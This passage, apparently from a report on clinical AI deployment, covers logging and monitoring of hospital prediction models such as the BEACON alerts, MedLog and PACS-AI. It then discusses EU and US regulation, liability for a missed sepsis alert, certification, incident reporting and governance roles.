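| Inputs | Lactate of 1.8 mmol/L, measured six hours ago, and the other inputs |
| Artifacts | Intermediate results, such as how much each input contributed |
| Outputs | The estimated risk, and whether an alert appeared |
| Outcomes | Circulatory failure at 17:20 |
| Feedback | The doctor's comment that the alert was useful |

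An ordinary patient record contains the lactate result and the later failure, but usually doesn't show which data the model had at 14:05. If a nurse enters a 14:00 blood pressure at 16:00, someone reading the record next month will see a value that the model did not have at 14:05. Hospital audit logs can show that a doctor opened the patient's chart after an alert, but not which version of the model produced the alert or how close the previous score had been to the threshold.

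Outcomes and feedback arrive after the prediction, so the *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, which leads the project, splits each record into separate messages that share an identifier. The software adds later information in a new message and leaves earlier messages unchanged. This makes the log more useful after an incident, when someone might be tempted to alter it.

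To save work, the Bern unit stored pointers to values in its research database instead of copying the values. The pointers preserve a record of the model's inputs only if the database keeps the old values when someone corrects them.

A log also needs the predictions that did not lead to an alert, and the Bern unit kept all of them. In a MedLog pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, software that monitored 15 tetanus patients created a record only when the estimated probability passed 50%. Reviewers can use those records to count false alerts, but without the lower scores they cannot examine why the model missed a patient who got worse.

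### What the pilot found

The pilot produced 223,840 records from 212 admissions in the sub-units using BEACON, or about three and a half days of predictions per patient. Of these patients, 112 (53%) developed circulatory failure, compared with 31% in the data behind the 2019 study. The pilot included only emergency admissions, which could explain the higher rate.

| | AUC, circulatory failure | AUC, respiratory failure |
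|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Men | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Under 50 | | 0.97 |
| 65 or older | | 0.82 |

Both circulatory figures are well below the 0.94 that Hyland and colleagues found in past data. Some of the gap may be due to the different mix of patients or to treatment that prevented a predicted failure. In early February 2026, the difference in AUC between the sexes briefly reached 0.31 and crossed a warning limit. MedLog's developers plausibly attribute this to the small number of patients in each 18-day period. The limit was also unreliable because they had estimated normal variation from only two periods.

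The most worrying finding was that, among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last lactate result got older. The model had evidently learned that doctors test lactate more often when they are worried, so it gave patients a lower risk when they had no recent test. A nurse might see the score fall and conclude that the patient was improving when nobody had repeated the test.

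Hyland and colleagues had anticipated this problem and found only a minor effect. But their test left out periods with too little lactate or blood pressure data to tell whether the circulation was failing, and old results matter most in those periods. Showing the age of the last lactate result beside the score would be a simple precaution.

The alerts may in turn affect how often staff measure lactate. Staff measured it within four hours of 74% of new circulatory alerts and 60% of randomly chosen times without an alert in the same patients. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high with an alert (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). The alert may have prompted the test, or the doctor may have noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alert. If BEACON also ran in silent mode in the control sub-units, the researchers could separate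 these explanations by measuring how often staff tested lactate after hidden alerts.

More lactate testing would make BEACON look more accurate, because circulatory failure counts only if a test shows raised lactate. More blood cultures would have the same effect for the Epic sepsis model.

### From the log to the first-hour rule

The researchers could work out the first-hour rule from the log in a few steps:

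1. They took the time of every alert and calculated how long the patient had been in the unit.
2. They counted alerts for each hour of the first three days, separately for patients who later developed circulatory failure and those who did not.
3. They found that alerts were concentrated in the first hour after admission.
4. They derived a rule that BEACON should not show alerts during that period.

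The concentration is unsurprising because time since admission was the third most important variable in the 2019 model. An early alert is also less useful than a later one. Staff are already examining a newly admitted emergency patient, connecting monitors and taking blood, so they are unlikely to need a reminder that the patient may deteriorate.

The rule is risky because it silences BEACON when it misses the fewest failures. In past data, sensitivity was over 95% for failures in the first eight hours and about 83% after the first day. A patient whose circulation fails 50 minutes after admission would now get no warning. If an alert would have appeared after ten minutes and the risk is still high at one hour, staff lose 50 minutes of warning. That is a substantial loss, because the first alert in the 2019 study came two and a half hours before failure on average. The delay could be longer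 if BEACON counts a withheld alert as shown and then starts its usual silent period.

Apparently no one has published a count of patients who deteriorated after a withheld alert. The trial will measure deaths and organ failure, but it compares BEACON with usual care, so it cannot isolate the effect of the rule. Changing the alerts during the trial would also give earlier and later patients different versions of the intervention. The unit could check the rule without another trial, as long as BEACON keeps storing the scores it does not show. Someone would have to review each failure that occurred in the first few hours and ask whether staff had recognised the danger by the time BEACON would have alerted them.

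### PACS-AI and its versioned labels

MedLog specifies what to record but lets the hospital decide how to respond to a bad result. PACS-AI, a free platform for running AI on medical images, includes a procedure for responding. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six Canadian hospitals. The platform fetches new images from the hospital's archive, runs the models that apply to them and shows the results in an image viewer.

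Each version of a model has a facts label that lists its intended use, suitable patients, performance overall and by group, known failures and the date of its last validation. A model without a label cannot appear on clinicians' screens. The platform continually recalculates performance by group. If a figure breaches a limit, the model must be revalidated in silent mode. If that does not resolve the problem, the hospital returns to the previous version.

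One drawback of automatic limits is that chance variation can trigger revalidation. Under a rule like this, the February fluctuation in Bern could have done so, though it was probably chance. Kadoury and colleagues report no case in which a breach led to revalidation or rollback, so it is unknown how often either would happen.

They report that an audit of all the models found missing files and a label that named the wrong type of image, before any affected model reached clinicians. The same model could also give different results with different versions of a common software library. Each model now comes with ten test examinations, and a hospital has to reproduce the expected results before using the model.

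Most of the evidence from live use comes from the Montreal Heart Institute, where models estimate heart function from X-ray films of the coronary arteries. In about six weeks of 2026, the models completed 515 of 607 jobs. The other 92 failed because the imaging study did not contain the right kind of images. Clinicians rated 15% of the reports from all models over 13 weeks, and 78% of the 638 ratings were positive. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the model had missed a relevant finding. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians tend to review flagged cases and cases where they disagree with the model, so the approval rate does not measure accuracy.

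A label can also leave an important question open. DeepRV, which looks for weakness in the right side of the heart, had an AUC of 0.83 in 82 patients with a severe type of heart attack. But the paper's supplement gives an AUC of 0.65 for all patients with this type of heart attack, a group similar to the one tested prospectively. The paper does not explain the difference.

### What works so far

| | What exists | Evidence from use | Still unknown |
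|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Two models with live alerts | More lactate tests after alerts, without proof of cause | Effect on deaths and organ failure |
| MedLog | A record format and software | Usable records from four pilots | Whether logging improves care |
| First-hour rule | A limit on when BEACON shows alerts | Alerts were concentrated in that hour | Whether withholding them is safe |
| PACS-AI labels | A label for each version of a model | An audit found defects before clinical use | Whether clinicians use the labels |
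| PACS-AI rollback | A procedure for breached limits | No reported case | Whether it works in practice |

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) describes the protocol as validated in four pilots. The pilots do show that very different systems can use the same format. In New York, for example, MedLog recorded 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model that estimates whether patients will miss appointments, and the researchers found that the model became less accurate in severe weather. In San Diego, repeated runs of a language model that reads notes for sepsis reports agreed 95% of the time, which measures the model's consistency but not its accuracy.

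### Storage, privacy and cost

Storage is a minor problem for a system like BEACON. A full 60-bed unit would produce 17,280 sets of predictions a day, and storing all 900 or so inputs each time would take only about 120 megabytes. Images and language models need far more space, and MedLog's developers expect a hospital that logs all its AI to produce gigabytes or even terabytes a day. They suggest recording everything during pilots and after updates, and only a sample or the high-risk cases at other times. But a log of high-risk cases would have the same gap as the tetanus records, so it should always include a random sample of ordinary predictions.

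The records contain health data and need the same protection as the patient record. A privacy assessment of PACS-AI under Québec law found no fundamental obstacle, largely because the images stay inside the hospital. It led to rules for each site, such as mentioning AI on the imaging consent form and setting dates for destroying data. These rules make it harder to keep all the data indefinitely for possible later research.

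Staff may also have reason to worry about a log that identifies them, because it can show who ignored which alert. In the tetanus pilot, doctors ignored more alerts about patients with the most severe disease. MedLog's developers suggest that the deterioration may already have been obvious, or that the doctors were tired of alerts. A manager who saw only the totals could mistake good judgement for carelessness. Staff who expect to be judged by these totals might also acknowledge every alert without reading it, which would ruin the data. MedLog's developers recommend giving clinicians a strong say in how a hospital governs the log. A hospital could also report responses only for whole units and decide in advance who may look up a name and why.

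A hospital can log some models without the supplier's help by recording the data that pass between the model and the hospital's other systems. It would still need the supplier to identify the exact version or provide intermediate results. Suppliers may refuse, since someone with enough inputs and outputs could build a copy of the model. The Bern pilot did not test whether an outside supplier would cooperate, because BEACON's own developers took part in it. The New York pilot is more encouraging, as it covered a commercial model and an Epic employee was among MedLog's developers.

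The pilots' published results do not include a cost per hospital. The PACS-AI software is free, but each site has to connect it to its own archive and network and needs graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Kadoury and colleagues found daily operation harder than the work on the models. A hospital also has to pay someone to read the log, and in Bern a research team running a trial did that work.

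## Who is responsible under law, certification and incident reporting

Suppose a 60-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery on a general ward. A sepsis model recalculates his risk all night, but his score stays just below the alert threshold because his latest blood results are ten hours old. The nurse checks on him twice, sees no alert and has sicker patients to look after. In the morning a doctor recognises sepsis and starts antibiotics about six hours late, and the man survives but loses a foot.

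It is hard to say who was at fault in this invented case. The model missed a patient, as every model sometimes does. The hospital had chosen the threshold from a range the supplier recommended, and the nurse did what nurses on that ward usually do. Brodersen and colleagues warn that when human control exists formally but is superficial in practice, responsibility can become so diffuse that patients are less safe. The man's legal position depends on the country, whether the software is a medical device and when the supplier first sold it.

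### What EU device law already requires

The main law in force for such software is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It covers software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products) must examine it before sale. The Copenhagen emergency service began using its system without settling whether these rules applied. A hospital can build software for its own patients without involving a notified body if, among other conditions, the market offers no suitable equivalent.

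Before the man's operation, the manufacturer had to state what the software was for and how well it performed. It also had to run post-market surveillance, which means actively collecting data on the device's performance for as long as it is in use, rather than just waiting for complaints. The manufacturer must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes.

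The manufacturer normally has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the national authority, or 10 days if the patient died. It then has to investigate the incident and correct any fault. The authority reviews the investigation and can restrict the device or take it off the market.

A missed case may not count as an incident. The regulation defines an incident mainly as a malfunction, a decline in performance, a use error caused by the design, or inadequate information from the manufacturer. If the instructions state that the model catches 60% of sepsis cases, one missed case is consistent with the stated performance. In a hospital with 100 cases a year, 40 misses would be expected, while 55 would be about three standard deviations above that and would suggest a real decline. The manufacturer can't detect such a decline unless the hospital counts the sepsis patients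 who had no alert and reports the number to it.

The regulation puts few duties on a hospital that only buys a device. Member states must encourage health professionals and patients to report suspected serious incidents, but whether a hospital must report them depends on national law. The nurse and doctor have their ordinary professional duty to assess the patient regardless of the score.

### The AI Act's duties and the postponed dates

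The AI Act would require more of the hospital. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Awareness of automation bias matters most when the software fails to raise an alert, because there is then no output to override.

Article 26 sets out what the hospital has to do as the deployer:

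- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system operates.
- Keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.
- Suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.
- Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

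None of this applies to the man's hospital yet. Brodersen and colleagues urged hospitals to prepare for August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start:

| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need assessment by a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
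| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The third row gives hospitals and suppliers a reason to keep an old model unchanged. A supplier that replaced an ageing sepsis model in 2029 could bring the replacement under the Act, while one that left the old model in use as its performance drifted would avoid the extra duties. There may also be disputes over whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design. The 2030 deadline limits the problem for public authorities, but it may not apply to private hospitals.

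According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. The provider's duty to monitor a high-risk system after sale is in a later chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed chapter, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor. This makes little practical difference for medical devices, because device law already requires similar monitoring.

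The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. The amendment also extends to deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Brescia hospital could not have used this permission for its X-ray system because it had not recorded patients' ethnicity.

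The European Commission may limit some of the AI Act's requirements for devices where device law already gives equal protection. An excerpt in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives a deadline of 2 August 2027 for these decisions and lists the articles they can affect. The list does not include Article 26, which covers the hospital's own duties, so these decisions would not change those duties.

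A second proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), goes further. It would simplify device law and move it to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that part, and the EU is supposed to write equivalents of Articles 8 to 15 into the product laws. The hospital's duties in Article 26 are outside that range and could be lost. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns against removing medical devices from the Act's direct scope in this way. The association represents German testing companies, some of which earn money by assessing devices, but the legal risk it describes is real. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the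 device reform in December, so a hospital planning for August 2028 does not yet know which duties it will have.

### What the patient has to prove in Europe

Breaking any of these rules can lead to fines or a product's withdrawal, but the man does not automatically receive compensation. He can claim against the manufacturer for a defective product, or against the hospital or its staff for negligent care. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims follow national law.

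A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and holds the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence. The patient still has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link. However, if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

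The man's hospital bought its model earlier, so he falls under the 1985 directive, which contains none of these presumptions and does not mention software. Like a family in the Copenhagen case, he would need details that only the supplier has.

Even with full disclosure, one missed case is weak proof of a defect. The man would also need to show, for example, that the model performed worse than the supplier stated, that it was known to fail when blood results were old, or that the instructions did not mention this. The log is the best evidence because it shows the score and the age of the results at each moment. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the new directive gives a patient three years to bring a claim, counted from when he knew or should have known the relevant facts. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the evidence before the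 patient learns that a model was involved.

Causation can defeat the claim even if the man proves a defect. Suppose 30% of similar patients lose a limb when treatment is six hours late and 20% when it is on time. If timely treatment never does harm, the probability that the delay caused his injury is

$$\frac{0.30-0.20}{0.30}\approx 33\%$$

A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would reject the claim, because the delay did not more than double the risk. Some countries, including France, allow compensation for the lost chance instead. Denmark has a public scheme that compensates patients without proof of negligence, for instance when an experienced specialist would have acted differently and avoided the injury. Under such a scheme, the man could focus on how his care should have gone and would not need to understand the model.

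### The same missed alert in the United States

Software for clinicians escapes regulation as a device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions in a 2016 law:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

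A sepsis alert is most likely to fail the fourth condition, because a nurse with half a minute can't review a score built from dozens of inputs. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical conditions such as sepsis as a device. In January 2026 it relaxed the guidance in some respects, for example for software that gives a single recommendation. Bayesian Health's sepsis device has FDA clearance, but the original Epic model spread without it.

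The software's classification determines whether the man's injury must be reported. If the software is a device and may have contributed to the serious injury, the hospital has ten working days to report it to the manufacturer, which then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA. The hospital would have to report a death to the FDA as well as to the manufacturer. If the software is not a device, neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has to make these reports.

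Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

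This duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so it would not have covered race in the algorithm that predicted costs, because race was not an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital has to discover the problem some other way. When judging whether efforts were reasonable, the government may consider the hospital's size and resources and what the developer told the hospital.

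If the man sues for malpractice, he generally has to prove that staff or the hospital fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused his injury. He could lose here too because of the calculation above, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. Claims against the supplier are harder to predict because state courts differ on whether software is a product. Federal law also blocks many claims about devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process, but most AI devices went through a less strict one, so their suppliers have less protection.

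### What the Joint Commission's certificate covers

Private organisations have tried to fill some of the gaps in US regulation. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that the New Jersey health system received the certificate in August. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, had planned the certification as a follow-up to guidance it published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group.

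The guidance asks a hospital to have:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- privacy protection and openness with patients
- data security
- continuing monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of safety events involving AI
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

These elements concern how an organisation manages its AI. A hospital can have a committee, a monitoring policy and a training course while its sepsis model misses two-thirds of cases. Good management should make somebody more likely to notice, but the certificate does not establish how many cases the model misses, whether it works equally well in different groups, or whether it improves patient outcomes. The man's lawyer would need the hospital's monitoring results to find out.

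Hackensack Meridian's medical informatics chief told Hughes that the health system had been refining its AI governance for years. It was probably well prepared, so its success does not show how an average hospital would do. The certificate may go mainly to organisations that already have good governance, rather than lead them to improve it. Z-Inspection is also voluntary and has the same selection problem.

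URAC, another US accreditation body, runs a programme with separate tracks for organisations that develop AI and organisations that use it. Accrediting developers could help with problems a hospital can't solve alone, such as a supplier that doesn't test new versions. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes the process from the point of view of an organisation that went through it and has an interest in the accreditation's reputation. As with the Joint Commission, URAC's approval of an organisation is weak evidence about a particular model in a particular ward.

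Neither programme appears to have been compared with ordinary hospital governance. A useful test would be to compare how many models in certified and uncertified hospitals have a named owner, a recent local measurement of PPV and a record of someone acting on a bad result.

### Reporting errors that look like ordinary delays

In August 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to errors and risks involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Because ECRI collects reports from many healthcare providers, it could notice similar problems at several hospitals using the same software, whereas a single hospital would probably see only an isolated case.

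The Joint Commission and URAC periodically review an organisation's arrangements, whereas ECRI learns about particular failures after they happen. US law generally keeps reports to registered patient safety organisations confidential and out of lawsuits, so that staff will speak openly. If ECRI's AI reports have this protection, they may prevent another injury but not help the man prove his case. Reporting to ECRI also does not replace any report the hospital must make to the manufacturer or the FDA.

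The biggest obstacle to reporting a missed alert is that nobody may recognise it as an AI error. A false alert is visible on the screen, but on the morning after the man's bad night, staff see only a late diagnosis of sepsis. The nurse does not know that the man's score came within a point of the threshold. The incident form would need a field for whether a model was running, and someone would have to look up its scores.

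Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is. If ECRI received 20 reports about one supplier and five about another, the first supplier might have the worse model, four times as many customers, or customers who report more carefully. To calculate a rate, ECRI would need to know how many patients each model had scored and how many of them developed sepsis.

### How many hospitals check their models

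In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital technology, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked models for accuracy with their own data and 44% had checked for bias. So about 40% of all hospitals used models they had tested locally for accuracy, and about 29% used models they had tested for bias.

Federal figures from the following year's survey are much better. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of these, 82% reported checking it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after deployment. Some of the improvement is probably real, but a rise in bias checking from 44% to 74% in one year is surprisingly large, and the two analyses may have counted partial checks differently. Hospitals also reported on their own behaviour, and a manager could truthfully answer yes after testing one model once, or after a check that nobody repeated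 when the model changed.

Small hospitals are less likely to have such models. About half of critical access hospitals, which are mostly rural and have no more than 25 beds, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with about 80% of other hospitals. Use was also lower in independent hospitals (37%) than in those in a larger system (86%).

Small hospitals that do use models have a harder time checking them. A 25-bed hospital might have ten sepsis cases a year, and if the model flags eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. Checking more carefully would not narrow it much. Small hospitals would need to pool their results, ideally with others that use the same version and threshold, and most would need a larger hospital or the supplier to do the analysis. The supplier has the data and the skills but also has an interest in the result.

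### Patients who review hospital AI

US healthcare organisations largely exclude patients from decisions about AI, which clinicians, data scientists and ethicists dominate, according to *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026). Stanford Health Care is an exception because it has a patient panel, which STAT News covered in May 2026 in *How Stanford patients help expose 'fault lines' in health AI adoption*.

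Stanford HEAL-AI Lab's *Patient Partner Panel* describes a panel of ten volunteers who joined in autumn 2024, were trained in the basics of AI and are paid for their time. Before each assessment, the lab's ethics team writes a plain-English description of the proposed tool, covering what it does, why its proposers want it, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff. Four panel members then discuss it in a video call with a moderator. All members can later suggest changes to the ethics team's draft report. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports 14 members and monthly groups, so the panel may have grown.

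The ethicists combine patients' views with those of clinicians and developers, and make recommendations to the health system's leaders. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* mentions alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws among the subjects patients have influenced. Patients know more about overnight blood draws than most developers do. A model that needs a fresh blood result at 4 a.m. may be more accurate, but the patient has to be woken for the draw. For the man with sepsis, a panel might have asked what happens overnight when nobody takes new blood.

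After a year, Mello and colleagues reported that the panel gave useful advice without delaying assessments. Their evidence is their own experience as the lab's two directors and two members of the panel. The volunteers came from a group of patients already working with the hospital, and some had long careers in computer science, so they may differ from patients who distrust the hospital or speak little English.

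It also matters whether the hospital has to respond to the panel. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* distinguishes patients who help design a system from patients who help oversee it in use, and argues that their involvement stays consultative unless a specific body is responsible for receiving their input and acting on it. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes two separate boards at the Mayo Clinic. One, made up of patients and community members, comments on projects, and the other assesses whether a technology is suitable for clinical use. Requiring the hospital to reply in writing whenever it rejects the patients' advice would be a simple way to connect such boards.

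### Who should do what

The laws and certificates leave each hospital to name the people responsible. The following division is a proposal, and it assumes the hospital has already decided what to measure and how often:

| Role | Who | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the model | A senior clinician in the service that uses the alerts | Chooses the threshold, ensures that staff can respond, and justifies keeping the system |
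| Reads the monitoring results | An analyst in the quality department, outside that service | Reports every month to the owner and the safety committee, including missed cases |
| May switch it off | The owner by day and the senior doctor on call at night | Suspends alerts without waiting for the supplier or a committee |
| Tells patients | The hospital in general, and the treating doctor after an injury | Explains that a model is in use and what part it played |

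The owner should be a clinician because the main decisions concern care. An IT manager can keep the software running but can't decide how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions. Someone else should also read the results, since the owner may have argued for buying the system and would be reporting on her own decision. A small hospital could share an analyst with neighbouring hospitals, but it still needs its own owner.

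A model should be easier to switch off than to switch back on. The doctor on call at night may have little information, and suspending a useful model can also harm patients, so she needs a short list of sufficient reasons, such as a failed data feed. She also has to tell every ward that the alerts have stopped, or staff will still be reassured when they see none. Before a restart, the analyst should confirm that the fault is gone and the owner should agree to it. The contract should require the supplier to announce new versions in advance, answer questions about incidents and provide the information needed to investigate them.

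*Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) illustrates that hospital leaders still disagree on this question. The AI Act will require deployers to inform people about systems such as those for emergency calls, but this provision does not cover most medical devices on wards. A caller reporting a cardiac arrest has no time for an explanation, so an emergency service would have to inform the public in advance. On a ward, a notice at admission could state which predictions the hospital uses and whom to ask about them. Asking patients to consent to every prediction would be impractical, and a patient who refused might lose a safeguard without understanding it.

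A general notice is not enough after an injury. In the man's case, the analyst should preserve the log on the day of the diagnosis, before any automatic deletion, and the owner should check whether other patients with old blood results had misleadingly low scores. The man may not otherwise learn that he had a score, so the treating doctor should tell him that his antibiotics were late, that a model was running and did not alert anyone, and how he can obtain his records and make a claim.
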